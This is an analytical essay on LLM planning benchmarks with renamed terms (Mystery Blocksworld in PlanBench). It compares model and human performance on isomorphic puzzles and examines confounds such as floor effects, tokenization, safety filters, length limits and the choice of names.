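If GPT-4 failed because it didn't know the problem was about blocks, telling it should help. Valmeekam and colleagues tested this in their 2024 paper by giving GPT-4 the deceptive rules and a complete key to the five predicates and four actions. They suggested that it think in terms of alphabet blocks on a table, and reminded it to translate its answer back into the original terms.

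Language models are good at translating between equivalent descriptions, and GPT-4 could solve about 35% of the plain problems. The group reasoned that a model able to combine these two skills should close much of the gap between its plain and disguised scores, but GPT-4 solved 10% of the disguised problems.

Suppose GPT-4 translates the problem into blocks, solves it at its usual rate of 35%, and then translates the plan back. If both translations succeed with probability t, the expected score is 0.35t. A score of 10% means that t is about 0.29, so the translations would have had to fail on roughly seven problems in ten. That seems implausibly bad for nine short entries. More likely, GPT-4 often didn't follow this procedure at all. The prompt only said that translating might be helpful.

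This affects the three conclusions differently. The first, that success depends on the names, still holds and can be made more specific. GPT-4 was now given the meaning of every term, so missing information about the domain cannot be the main cause of its failure. It apparently needed the familiar words in the problem itself, not just a list of what the strange words stood for.

A lower score on the disguised version gives some support to the pattern-matching conclusion, because a system that retrieves text needs familiar words to retrieve it with. Valmeekam and colleagues take the low scores as a sign that the models are essentially approximate retrievers. But a model that reasons with frequent slips would also do badly, since translating in both directions adds more places to slip, so the test doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. A better test would use separate prompts to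 translate the problem, solve it and translate the plan back. If GPT-4 did well on each, the difficulty would lie in combining them.

The test complicates the third conclusion. A solver given the key no longer has to reason abstractly, because it can think about ordinary blocks throughout. GPT-4 still scored only 10%, so at least some of its trouble with disguised problems came from something other than abstract reasoning, perhaps from matching terms between two vocabularies. A defender of the conclusion could reply that applying a nine-entry key consistently is a simple form of abstract reasoning. In that case the test supports the conclusion, but "abstract reasoning" then covers much more than planning from stated rules.

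### Why scores near zero say little about ability

When a test is so hard that nearly everyone scores zero, it can't distinguish someone who almost succeeds from someone who has no idea. Psychologists call this a floor effect. Planning problems are especially prone to it because a single wrong action makes the whole plan invalid.

A small drop in a model's accuracy on individual facts can reduce its score to nearly zero. Suppose a plan has eight actions, each action requires the model to get five facts right, and mistakes are independent. If p is the chance of getting one fact right, the chance of a valid plan is p⁴⁰.

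| Accuracy on each fact | Chance of a valid plan | Expected successes out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 97.4% | 35% | 209 |
| 95% | 13% | 77 |
| 90% | 1.5% | 9 |
| 85% | 0.15% | 1 |
| 50% | less than one in a trillion | 0 |

Under these assumptions, a drop from 97.4% to 85% accuracy on each fact would cut the number of problems GPT-4 solves from 210 to one. A model with 50% accuracy would get practically the same score as one with 85%. The real process is certainly more complicated, because if mistakes simply accumulated like this, GPT-4 should have done clearly better on plain problems with short solutions, and it didn't. But even if the exact formula is wrong, a moderate loss of accuracy can look like a total loss of ability.

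The floor also distorts comparisons between models. Once the disguised score is close to zero, the gap mostly measures how well the model does on the plain version. With one worked example, the renaming gap was 4.5 percentage points for InstructGPT-3, 30 for GPT-4 and about 44 for Llama 3.1 405B. InstructGPT-3 scored only 7% on the plain version, so its gap could not have been larger than 7 points, and its small gap doesn't show that it depended least on names.

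For very weak models, a lower score may not be evidence of a real gap. Valmeekam and colleagues found that BLOOM, an openly available model, solved four of 250 plain problems and none of 50 disguised ones. Even if the disguise made no difference, a model with a 1.6% success rate would have a 45% chance of failing all 50.

When comparing prompts with and without an example, Valmeekam and colleagues warn that the uniformly poor results on the disguised version "do not provide too clear a picture". In the PlanBench paper, they suggest adding a score for partly correct plans.

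One of GPT-4's failures in the feedback experiment shows what such a score could pick up. The problem was again to put c on a, with a on b and d on c. After five failed attempts, GPT-4 proposed a plan that amounts to this in plain names:

```
unstack a b
put-down a
pick-up b
stack b a
unstack d c
put-down d
pick-up c
stack c a
```

The last action fails because b is in the way. Deleting the third and fourth actions leaves a valid plan. GPT-4 didn't make this correction. Its next reply was that the goal was impossible, and it gave the same answer until its attempts ran out. The near miss and the claim of impossibility both score zero.

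Valmeekam and colleagues collected one measure that can detect partial success. They gave GPT-4's plans to LPG as starting points and counted the steps LPG needed to repair them. For comparison, they also started LPG from an empty plan and from random plans of the same length as GPT-4's.

| Starting plan | Average steps, plain | Average steps, disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| Random | 20.1 | 20.5 |
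| GPT-4's | 8.9 | 16.1 |

With plain names, starting from GPT-4's plans nearly halved LPG's work, although about two thirds of those plans were invalid. With deceptive names, the plans didn't help, and LPG did slightly better starting from nothing. LPG's final plans also differed more from GPT-4's originals, by an average of 7.8 edits with deceptive names and 4.2 with plain ones. GPT-4's performance therefore fell a lot even on a measure that gives credit for plans that are close to correct.

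Nearly all of GPT-4's plans for the disguised version failed, but they beat random plans by 4.4 steps, compared with 11.2 steps for the plain version. So they contained some information about the solution. GPT-4 may not have got this information from the rules, because a plan that copied the order of actions in the worked example would probably also beat a random one.

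## How people fare on renamed problems

Valmeekam and colleagues expect reasoning to still work when the names in a problem are changed. Since people can reason, one way to check this is to test them on the same problem under different names. The group tested people in 2023, but only on plain Blocksworld.

### The human score on plain Blocksworld

Valmeekam and colleagues recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and gave each of them one random problem from the benchmark. The participants read the same description of the rules as the models and worked through an example first. Thirty-nine of them (78%) found a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were as short as possible, although nobody had asked for the shortest. GPT-4 solved 34% of the full set after one example.

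With only 50 people, chance could move this score by about 11 percentage points either way. Valmeekam and colleagues tested a similar group of 23 as a control for another experiment. That group did about as well, with 17 valid plans (74%).

The participants worked in fairly good conditions. The instructions recommended pen and paper and said the study would take 25 to 35 minutes. Besides an hourly wage, each person started with a 50-cent bonus, which doubled for a valid plan and was lost for an invalid one. Participants first wrote the plan in their own words and then rebuilt it by choosing actions from a list, so nobody could fail by misspelling a name, which is a much greater risk with a sixteen-character string than with "pick up the red block". The researchers also read the written versions, in case someone had picked the wrong action from the list.

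Even so, 11 of the 50 people failed when the problem used plain names and they could see the rules. A few may not have tried very hard, but others presumably lost track of a block or misread a rule. If each plan involves 40 facts, as assumed earlier, a disguise that lowered people's accuracy on each fact from 99.4% to 97% would lower their score from 78% to 30%. The real drop might be smaller, because people can check their work and fix mistakes.

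Neither version of the 2023 paper gives a human score for Mystery Blocksworld, so the 78% can't show how much people depend on the names, though some readers have guessed. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 online essay, says that phrases like "pain object" conflict with normal English usage, and calls the random-string version "nearly incomprehensible to a human". That is probably right for someone who reads the prompt once. Someone with half an hour and a pen could start by replacing each string with a single letter, which would make the problem look much less daunting.

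### Puzzles with the same structure and different stories

Psychologists have studied isomorphic problems since the 1970s. Two problems are isomorphic when their states and moves match one-to-one, as those of a planning problem and its disguised copy do. *Problem Solving and Cognitive Skill Acquisition* (VanLehn, 1988) reviews the early experiments.

Some changes to a puzzle's story don't affect how people solve it. In the Missionaries and Cannibals puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a small boat without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. Several researchers replaced the two groups with elves and men, or with other pairs of creatures. According to VanLehn, this had no measurable effect on how long people took or which moves they made. He takes this as evidence that people treat the puzzle as a formal problem.

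But this change was milder than a Blocksworld disguise. The river, the boat and the act of crossing kept their names, so people could picture the situation as easily as before. It was like calling the blocks "object a" and "object b" but keeping the words "on" and "stack".

John Hayes and Herbert Simon made a more drastic change to the Tower of Hanoi. In that puzzle, the solver moves three disks of different sizes between three pegs, one at a time, and may never put a disk on a smaller one. Hayes and Simon replaced the disks and pegs with three monsters and three globes, each in three sizes, and asked people to give every monster a globe of its own size. In one version, Monster Move, the monsters pass globes to each other. In the other, Monster Change, they keep their globes and change the globes' sizes. Kotovsky and Kushmerick (1991), in *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty*, print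 the rules of both, which line up with the original like this:

| Tower of Hanoi | Monster Move | Monster Change |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest disk | Largest globe | Largest monster's globe |
| Peg | Monster | Globe size |
| Move a disk to another peg | Pass a globe to another monster | Change a globe to another size |
| Only the top disk on a peg can move | A monster with two globes can pass only the larger | If two globes are the same size, only the larger monster's can change |
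| No disk may go on a smaller one | No globe may go to a monster holding a larger one | No globe may change to the size of a larger monster's globe |

All three versions have 27 legal arrangements, since each of three things can be in any of three places. They would be equally hard for a planner but not for people. Hayes and Simon found that Monster Change took people about twice as long as Monster Move. Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon tried a wider range of versions in 1985, and the hardest took 16 times as long as the easiest, the original puzzle with disks and pegs (29.39 minutes versus 1.83, according to VanLehn).

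The ratio of 16 is probably near the top of the range. In *Thinking With a Mouse*, Lewis and Spoor (1993) attribute the half-hour times to Hayes and Simon's 1977 work and report that a control group in the 1985 experiments needed only 14 minutes for Monster Change. That is still about seven times as long as people take to solve the puzzle with disks, which is about two minutes.

Kotovsky and Kushmerick attribute the difference to how much people have to hold in mind while they check a rule. In one experiment, people briefly saw a single move and judged whether it was legal. The more separate things they had to picture, the longer they took. With real disks, people can see which one is on top, but in Monster Change they have to imagine a globe at its new size and then compare it with another monster's globe.

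The two researchers built a computer model of this process with about five slots in working memory. A Monster Change rule takes up four or five of these slots at first, which leaves almost no room for planning ahead. Once the model has learned a rule, that rule takes up only one slot.

People solved the puzzles in two phases. They spent most of their time making slow moves, some of them illegal, and ended this first phase as far from the goal as when they started. Then they solved the whole puzzle in about a minute, with few errors and at roughly the same speed in every version. The story mainly affected how long people took to master the rules. After that they could plan, and they found the versions with monsters little harder than the one with disks.

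A language model can refer back to the rules in its prompt whenever it writes a word, so a limit of five items can't be assumed to apply to it. But the people were working from the rules in both versions, and an awkward description still made the rules harder to apply, which the previous section described only as a possibility.

Monster Change remained hard even when people could write things down. Six students whom Lewis and Spoor gave pencil and paper took 42 minutes on average, about twice as long as students who could change the globes on a screen with a mouse. Six people are too few for a reliable average. An earlier physical model with inflatable balloons had reduced the number of moves but otherwise did little to help untrained people. Lewis and Spoor argue that people struggle less with memory than with imagining what a move will do, because they are used to objects keeping their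 size. On this account, the screen helps by showing them the result.

Practice helps even when people don't see the connection between versions. In *Why Are Some Problems Easy?*, Gunzelmann and Blessing (2000) had 37 people solve 12 problems in each of three versions: the Tower of Hanoi, Monster Move and a puzzle about stripping paint. People generally got faster from one version to the next, but only two of the 37 could accurately describe what the versions had in common. Monster Move remained the hardest version and the Tower of Hanoi the easiest.

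A Blocksworld disguise seems closer to the monsters than to the elves. It keeps the form of the rules but removes words like "on" and "holding", which let a reader picture a stack of blocks and see at a glance that the bottom one can't move. I therefore expect people to be much slower on Mystery Blocksworld, at least until they learn the rules or realize they can draw the problem as blocks.

### Logic problems with familiar content

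The monster experiments measured how long people took to solve a problem, whereas PlanBench measures whether the answer is right. Research on logical reasoning shows that a problem's content can also change how often people get it right.

The best-known example is the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards show D, K, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, because only a D without a 3 would break the rule. Most people choose D and 3, or just D, and usually fewer than one in ten get it right.

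In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox gave 40 students a version of the Wason selection task about drinking. The cards stood for four people, with a drink on one side and an age on the other, and the rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Of the 40 students, 29 correctly checked the beer drinker and the underage person, but none solved the abstract version. This gap is larger than the gap between GPT-4's scores on Blocksworld and on its renamed version.

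The comparison isn't exact, though, because the two rules differ in more than names. The card rule is a claim that could be false, while the drinking rule is a law that people could break, and some psychologists think we reason differently about the two.

Syllogisms avoid this problem because their form can stay fixed while the words change. "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" is invalid, but many people accept it because the conclusion is true, a tendency psychologists call belief bias. In a 1983 study by Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard, people accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions and 56% of valid arguments with unbelievable ones.

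Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues gave people and language models both kinds of problem, along with simple inferences from one sentence to another. They released the work in 2022 and published it in 2024 as *Language Models, Like Humans, Show Content Effects on Reasoning Tasks*. People and models were both more accurate when the content supported the logically correct answer. Models also tended to be less confident on the items that took people longer. On the selection task, however, people did much worse than the large models and made different mistakes.

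### Slow reasoners and reasoners who never recover

The human results count against the claim that reasoning should be robust to a change of names. People solving the monster puzzles followed explicit rules and eventually planned their moves in pairs, one to clear the way and the next to make the move they wanted. This seems a fair example of abstract reasoning, yet the story still made an enormous difference to how long they took. So a renaming gap is compatible with abstract reasoning and can't, by itself, show that a model lacks it.

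A defender of the claim could consistently reply that people who fail the card selection task are also failing to reason abstractly. But by that standard nearly everyone lacks the ability on that task, and GPT-4's failure on Mystery Blocksworld no longer sets it apart from people.

A stronger reply is that people recover from their mistakes. The solvers in the monster experiments broke rules at first, but each time they had to take the move back and reread the rule, which taught them the rules well enough to finish quickly. The validator in the feedback experiment gave GPT-4 comparable help, but GPT-4 solved only 5 of 50 disguised problems in up to 15 further attempts. A person who made so little progress after 15 corrections would seem to have a problem other than slowness.

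I find this persuasive about GPT-4, with two reservations. First, the monster puzzles can be solved in about five moves, while some Mystery Blocksworld problems need 16, and nobody knows how many of the 50 participants would have recovered on those. Second, GPT-4's worst score came from a prompt that asked only for the actions, and a person who had to answer that way, with no notes and no time to learn the rules, might well score near zero.

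The reply also applies only to models that don't recover. According to Valmeekam and colleagues, the reasoning model o1-preview solved 97.8% of the plain problems, 52.8% with deceptive names and 37.3% with random strings. People also have a large renaming gap on the monster puzzles, so the human evidence gives no reason to treat a gap of this kind as a sign that the model isn't reasoning.

### A fair comparison with people

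A direct test would give people and models the same text, including the awkward grammar and the long strings. Both should also answer in the same format, either by typing the names or by choosing actions from a list.

People and models should also have the same chance to take notes, which means paper and enough time for people, and room to write out intermediate states for models. Researchers could record people's answers after, say, two minutes, ten minutes and an hour to see whether the disguise prevents them from solving the problem or only delays them. If either group gets feedback on illegal actions, the other should get it too.

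Incentives matter more for the disguised version than for the plain one. A one-dollar bonus for success may be enough to keep people working on a short puzzle about colored blocks, but many would still give up on a page of random strings, and their failures would then reflect impatience rather than poor reasoning. A larger bonus would help, as would asking participants afterwards whether they had stopped trying.

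Each participant should see only one version, because Gunzelmann and Blessing's results suggest that practice on one version would help with the other even if the person noticed no connection. If people solve 78% of plain problems, about 50 participants per version would usually be enough to detect a fall to 50% on renamed ones. Detecting a fall to 68% would take about 300.

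## Differences other than word meaning between the two versions

Ideally, the two prompts in a renaming test would differ only in the names. PlanBench's plain and disguised prompts also phrase the rules differently, and the new names can be longer, split into more tokens, or violent enough to trigger a safety filter. Any of these differences could lower a model's score on the disguised version even if the meanings of the words had no effect on its planning. Some other differences make the disguised version easier.

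### Two ways of writing the rules

PlanBench's English prompt for plain Blocksworld reads like someone explaining a game. It opens with the purpose, which is to arrange blocks into stacks, and some of its rules cover two actions at once. The disguised prompt has no purpose and no explanations. For each action, it lists the facts that must be true beforehand, those that become true and those that become false. Here is part of each prompt, condensed from the versions that Valmeekam and colleagues printed in 2024:

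| | Plain prompt | Deceptive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before picking up (attacking) | Hand is empty; block is on the table and clear | Province object, planet object, harmony |
| Meaning of "clear" ("province") | No block is on top of it and nobody has picked it up | No explanation |
| After picking up | Holding the block | Pain object becomes true; province object, planet object and harmony become false |
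| After putting down (succumbing) | Hand is empty | Province object, planet object and harmony become true; pain object becomes false |

Someone given the explanation of "clear" can tell from the stacks which blocks are free to move, without updating a list of clear blocks after every action. A model given the disguised prompt has to keep that list or work out for itself that an object is "province" when no other object craves it and it is not in pain.

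But the plain prompt also leaves rules out, including the rule that a block ends up on the table after someone puts it down. English speakers know this from the words "put down", but a solver that used only the written rules could never pick that block up again, because picking up requires the block to be on the table. The disguised prompt includes this rule. The second premise of the argument from renaming was that such a solver would do equally well on both versions, but with these two prompts it would do better on the disguised one.

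The random-string prompt has a different flaw. Its rules use "object_0" and "object_1" to mean any two objects, but the problem also contains particular objects with those names. A literal reader could conclude that no action applies to object_2. The preview version of o1 didn't make this mistake in the printed example, where its plan moves object_2. The deceptive prompt's rules avoid the ambiguity by using "object" and "other object".

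A prompt can also reveal the domain it is meant to disguise. Kharlapenko and colleagues use the word "objects" in their deceptive rules but "Block A", "Block B" and "Block C" in their example problem.

One experiment in *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* separates the effect of phrasing from the effect of names. It uses PlanBench's usual plain prompt and a second prompt that describes ordinary blocks in the disguised prompt's list style, with entries like "clear block, block on table, arm-empty". Scores are the number of correct plans out of 100. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini are reasoning models, and GPT-4o is not.

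| Model | Plain, usual phrasing | Plain, list style | Disguised, list style |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35 | 29 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85 | 86 | 21 |
| o3-mini | 87 | 96 | 74 |

GPT-4o solved six fewer problems with the list style, which could be chance, and o3-mini did better with it. Changing the names lowered scores far more. The disguised problems came from PlanBench, while the plain ones were new, so the two sets may differ in difficulty. A difference in difficulty can't explain GPT-4o's score of zero on the disguised problems, because GPT-4o had solved 213 of PlanBench's 600 problems with plain names. No such check is available for the two reasoning models, so the size of the gap between their plain and disguised scores is less certain.

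### Both versions in PDDL

PDDL makes for a cleaner comparison because its fixed layout leaves no room for an explanation of "clear" in one version and not the other. Valmeekam and colleagues tried GPT-4 both ways in 2023, on the same 600 problems:

| Prompt | Plain | Deceptive | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, no example | 210 | 1 | 35 |
| PDDL, no example | 106 | 3 | 17 |
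| English, one example | 206 | 26 | 30 |
| PDDL, one example | 75 | 17 | 10 |

The gap in PDDL is at most half as large, almost entirely because GPT-4 did worse on the plain version. Its disguised score was close to zero in both formats, so it could not fall much. English therefore helped GPT-4 mainly when the words were familiar. The 17-point gap is the better estimate of how much the names alone contributed when no example was given, and it is still far too large to be due to chance.

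Even PDDL files can differ in small ways. In the files that Valmeekam and colleagues printed in 2024, the plain version of "stack" calls its second block "?underob", while the random-string version calls it "?ob2". A language model reads the hint in "?underob" that this block goes underneath, although a planner treats the two files alike. The plain file also declares different language features at the top and doesn't give its variables a type.

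*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* applies the PDDL comparison to eight domains from the 2023 planning competition, including Blocksworld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and a delivery domain. Random strings replace the names of the actions, predicates and objects. The two worked examples in the prompt come from other domains, so a model can't copy their order of actions, as GPT-4 may have done in PlanBench. GPT-4.1 solved 20 of the plain problems and none of the disguised ones. This agrees with the Blocksworld results, although 20 successes are too few to measure the gap well.

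### Longer names and more tokens

Random strings split into many more tokens than ordinary words. In *CUTE* (2024), a test of how well models know the spelling of their tokens, ordinary words averaged 5.4 characters per token and random strings of consonants averaged 1.6. At 1.6 characters per token, each of the sixteen-character names used for o1 would take about ten tokens. The printed random-string prompt contains 52 of these names, which would take up roughly 520 tokens.

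The same name can also split into different tokens in different places. *Debugging code world models* (2026), a study of models that predict what a program will do, gives an example where the characters "-." form a single token on their own but never appear as that token inside "a-.-.b", and the model failed to find them in the longer text. Something similar could happen in the random-string prompt, which capitalizes each action's first letter in the opening list ("J4gv801gnu2it0yj") but not in the rules, so the model has to recognize that both forms name the same action.

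*Broken Tokens?* (2025) measured how much performance models lost when the same text was split into tokens in unusual ways, and found that the stronger models lost less. When ordinary test questions were split at random places, Qwen-2.5 kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama-3.1 kept 87.7% and OLMo-2 kept 73.1%. With one token per character, they kept 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%.

A loss of 7% on a whole question would not produce GPT-4's collapse, but small losses compound when a plan depends on many facts. In the earlier calculation, a plan depended on 40 facts and GPT-4 got each one right 97.4% of the time. If strange tokens reduced its accuracy on each fact by 6.6%, its score would drop from 35% to about 2%. The real loss per fact is probably much smaller, because the loss was measured on whole test questions, which usually take several steps too, but these measurements don't rule out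 a serious effect on long plans.

Copying seems to be a smaller problem, at least for recent models. In *Copying Under Repetition* (2026), leading models copied random strings accurately but failed on repetitive ones, such as one character repeated 300 times. Qwen3.5 returned 112 empty answers when asked to copy repetitive strings and none for fully random ones. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) also reports failures, but on strings made of only two symbols. The names in a random-string disguise are short and varied, so a current model should usually copy them correctly. GPT-4 may have copied them less reliably.

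Length does not appear to be the main cause of the renaming gap. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) tested whether models could apply the rules of 35 games for five steps and give the resulting state. Scores fell only mildly under any disguise, and they fell less with random strings than with generic placeholders or unrelated dictionary words. If length were the main cause, random strings should have done more harm than short names. This evidence is indirect because following rules for five steps is easier than finding a plan. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* provides more direct evidence. Qwen 2.5-72B solved far fewer of the same 40 Blocksworld problems after the names became short symbols like "act1" and "pred7", a drop that extra length can't explain.

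### Blocked answers

The safety filter that stopped Gemini 1.5 Pro from answering Mystery Blocksworld probably reacted to the prompt's repeated use of the words "attack" and "pain". It rated the other three risks it checks (sexual content, hate speech and harassment) as negligible.

Valmeekam and colleagues left Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on the disguised problems blank. The model solved 143 of the 600 plain problems without an example, so entering zero would have produced an apparent renaming gap of 24 points. That gap would have reflected the filter rather than the model's planning, because the filter reacted to the meanings of the words and kept the model from using the rules.

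Filters still block some model answers in 2026. *SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control robots, includes laboratory tasks with real hazards, such as a plan that would mix bleach with hydrochloric acid. A filter blocked Claude Fable 5.2's first answer in 32 of the test's single-turn episodes and blocked GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra five times each. *SayDo* counts blocked answers as refusals, which makes sense in a safety test, but a planning test should count them as missing.

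### Answers the checker can't read

A validator needs a plan in a fixed format, and some models find a correct plan but write it in a format the validator can't read. Kharlapenko and colleagues noticed that Nvidia's Llama Nemotron often did this. It scored 48% on plain Blocksworld and 19% on the disguised version. They mention the formatting problem in connection with the plain score, so it may have made the gap between the two scores look smaller. Llama Nemotron kept 40% of its plain accuracy on the disguised version, the highest share of the eight models they tested. If its true plain score were 80% and its disguised score were correct, it would have kept only 24%.

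The preview version of o1 didn't always follow formatting instructions, so Valmeekam and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite its answers in PDDL, and a short program removed stray symbols before the validator checked them. The converter might correct a misspelled name that the validator would have rejected, or introduce a new mistake. Either error is more likely with sixteen-character strings than with "stack", so the conversion could affect the two versions differently. Researchers could measure this by giving the converter plans whose correct form they know, including some with deliberate mistakes.

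The o1 results also come from prompts that differ in more than the names they use. The paper's main text describes the random-string test as using a new format, with full PDDL descriptions of the domain and the problem, but the example in its appendix is in English. If the main text is right, the deceptive test was in English and the random-string test was in PDDL. If the appendix is right, both were in English, but only the random-string prompt had the ambiguous "object_0". Either way, o1's lower score with random strings doesn't show that random strings are harder than misleading words.

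### Limits on reasoning length

Models write much more when they work on disguised problems. In tests by Kharlapenko and colleagues, QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, averaged 3,633 tokens on plain problems and 16,186 on disguised ones. The tests capped each response at 24,576 tokens. Given these averages, few plain attempts would come near the limit, but a fair number of disguised ones probably reached it. A model cut off before it writes its plan gets the same score as one that has no idea what to do.

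A tighter limit makes this worse. GPT-4.1, asked to reason step by step in the same tests, averaged 556 tokens on the plain version and 3,837 on the disguised one. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* allowed Qwen 2.5-72B only 2,048 tokens. A model that wrote as much as GPT-4.1 would typically have had ample room on the plain problems but been cut off on the disguised ones. Qwen 2.5-72B may well write less. A smaller model in its family averaged 1,479 tokens on disguised problems, which is under the limit but not by much.

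Researchers don't always control the limit on how much a model can reason. Valmeekam and colleagues found that the amount of hidden reasoning o1-preview used leveled off as problems got harder. They suspected that OpenAI had capped it, which may have lowered the model's scores.

### One naming, one domain and one attempt

A score on 600 problems has a chance error of about four points, but this accounts only for the choice of problems, not the choice of names. The standard deceptive disguise uses a single set of names, and QwQ-32B's accuracy ranged from 5% to nearly 50% across different sets made of real words. A study that uses one set could get a score anywhere in that range, however many problems it includes.

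Most of the evidence also comes from one domain. PlanBench includes a disguised version of Logistics, but the 2023 tables by Valmeekam and colleagues give Logistics results only with plain names. GPT-4 solved at most 28 of 200 of those problems, so its score could not have fallen much with disguised names.

They also ran each problem only once per prompt. They set GPT-4's temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, to zero and treated its output as fixed. But in 2024 they noted that OpenAI's models had never given fully repeatable answers even at zero, and o1-preview ran at a temperature of 1. A single run still gives a usable average over 600 problems, but it can't show whether a model that scores 50% always solves the same half of the problems or solves any given problem half the time. The first would suggest that the model can't solve certain problems, and the second that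 it can solve them but does so unreliably.

The problems are also small. In 2024 the group tested its 110 larger problems only with plain names, so those results can't show whether a disguise lowers performance more when plans are longer.

### A controlled renaming test

Both versions should use the same problems, because differences between problem sets can hide the effect of renaming. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Qwen 2.5-72B solved 30% of the plain problems and 35% of the disguised ones when the two sets were drawn separately. On 40 problems that it saw in both forms, it solved 67.5% with plain names and 40% with the disguise. The difference between 30% and 35% could easily be chance with 40 attempts per set, but a study with only those two numbers would have found no renaming gap.

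Using the same problems in both versions also reduces chance error. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 problems with plain names and 45 of 100 with disguised ones. If the two sets are unrelated, the 15-point gap has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. If the problems are the same, and the model solves 20 of them only in the plain version and 5 only in the disguised one, the gap is still 15 points but the margin of error falls to about 9.5, because problems with the same result in both versions no longer add noise.

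The wording should match too. It is simplest to give both versions in PDDL, with neutral variable names and no comments. For English, one program should fill the same sentence patterns with different names. The explanation of "clear" can either be removed from the plain prompt or be included in both, since "province" has an equivalent definition, that no other object craves the object and it is not in pain. A second program should then translate the English back into PDDL and compare it with the original rules, because a solver that checks only the PDDL files can't detect an error in the English. This comparison would have caught the faulty rule for "overcome", which also appears in the domain description that Valmeekam and colleagues printed in February 2023.

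The next step is to use several kinds of names:

| Version | pick-up | on |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | pick-up | on |
| Synonyms | grab | atop |
| Neutral symbols | act1 | pred7 |
| Misleading words | attack | craves |
| Random strings | u64y1a9apusmslxb | b6e9q4r60gagvdcn |

Synonyms are the most useful addition because they remove the exact words found in textbook versions of Blocksworld but keep their meaning. If a model does well with "grab" and badly with "act1", it depends on meaningful names. If it already does badly with "grab", it probably depends on the standard wording, or does worse after any change. Comparing neutral symbols with misleading words then shows how much the wrong meanings hurt performance, and comparing neutral symbols with random strings shows the effect of longer names and of splitting them into tokens. Shorter random strings would help separate these two effects.

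A comparison needs more than one naming of each kind, because QwQ-32B's scores on namings made of real words typically varied by about 12 points around their average. A single naming therefore leaves an uncertainty of roughly 24 points, and sixteen namings reduce it to about 6. Sixteen namings, with 100 problems each and three attempts per problem, require 4,800 attempts. At o1-preview's 2024 price of $42.12 per hundred problems, that would have cost about $2,000, slightly more than the $1,897.55 that Valmeekam and colleagues spent on their o1 experiments. The sixteen namings should also cover more than one domain, since a result from Blocksworld may depend on how often people write about stacking blocks.

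Every failed attempt then needs a label for the type of failure. A readable plan that breaks a rule is clearly a planning error, but a blocked or empty answer, an answer the checker can't read, and an answer cut off at the length limit are separate types that may not be. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* does part of this by counting refusals separately. It found none at any stage, so refusals can't explain the drop. But its refusal category also includes answers claiming that no plan exists. Those need their own label, because a model that wrongly calls a problem impossible, as o1-preview sometimes did, has still given an answer about the problem.

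Finally, the token limit should be high enough that almost no attempt reaches it in any version. Giving both versions the same limit isn't quite fair when one has names ten tokens long, since the model can write down fewer states before it runs out. Researchers can score the model at several limits, such as 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 tokens. If the gap between the two versions' scores closes as the limit rises, the disguise mainly makes the model need more tokens. If the gap stays the same after the model has stopped running out of tokens, the limit isn't the cause.

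## How the choice of new names affects the score

A disguise can lower a model's score by removing the helpful meanings of the plain names. It may also introduce wrong meanings that interfere with the model's use of the rules.

Meaningless names help separate these causes because they remove the helpful meanings without adding wrong ones. The drop in score from plain names to meaningless ones roughly estimates the effect of losing the helpful meanings. Any further drop from meaningless names to misleading words roughly estimates the effect of interference.

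### Fifteen namings of the same problems

Kharlapenko and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of namings. They took 300 Blocksworld problems with four blocks and wrote each one in 15 disguises, PlanBench's standard deceptive naming and 14 new ones. Before studying the new namings, they compared eight models on the plain problems and the standard disguise:

| Model | Plain | Standard deceptive naming |
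|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 21% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, step by step | 38% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, step by step | 40% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1, step by step | 92% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 66% | 10% |
| Llama Nemotron Super 49B | 48% | 19% |
| QwQ-32B | 96% | 35% |

The last four are reasoning models. Kharlapenko and colleagues say that reasoning models consistently did better than ordinary ones. But GPT-4.1, an ordinary model, beat both DeepSeek models on both versions when the prompt asked it to think step by step.

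QwQ-32B had the highest scores, so they used it to compare the namings. They later added five more namings to test their explanation of the results. Here are eleven of the twenty, with the replacements for pick-up, put-down, stack and unstack in that order:

| New action names | QwQ-32B's accuracy |
|---|---|
| whisper, banish, entangle, unmask | 48% |
| illuminate, silence, distill, divest | 47% |
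| summon, dismiss, fold, unravel | 34% |
| attack, succumb, overcome, feast | 33% |
| flixate, grample, chonder, sprill | 29% |
| chop, serve, season, taste | 27% |
| whisper, calculate, orbit, navigate | 24% |
| prosecute, acquit, testify, appeal | 14% |
| release, grasp, separate, combine | 7% |
| plant, harvest, nurture, prune | 5% |
| open, close, connect, disconnect | 5% |

With the standard naming, QwQ-32B scored 35% in the comparison of models and 33% here, a difference small enough to ignore. It scored 65% with names made of random strings, but it recognized those problems as Blocksworld, so Kharlapenko and colleagues left that naming out of their analysis of the model's internals.

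Even with only 100 problems per naming, chance could not produce a spread this wide, so the difference must come from the words.

Kharlapenko and colleagues noticed that the words in the lowest-scoring namings either formed a coherent story, such as gardening or a trial, or suggested actions that undo each other, such as "open" and "close". They concluded that models have more difficulty setting aside the ordinary meanings of related words. A word's effect on the score can depend on the other words in the naming. "Whisper" stands for picking up a block in two of these namings, but one scored 48% and the other 24%.

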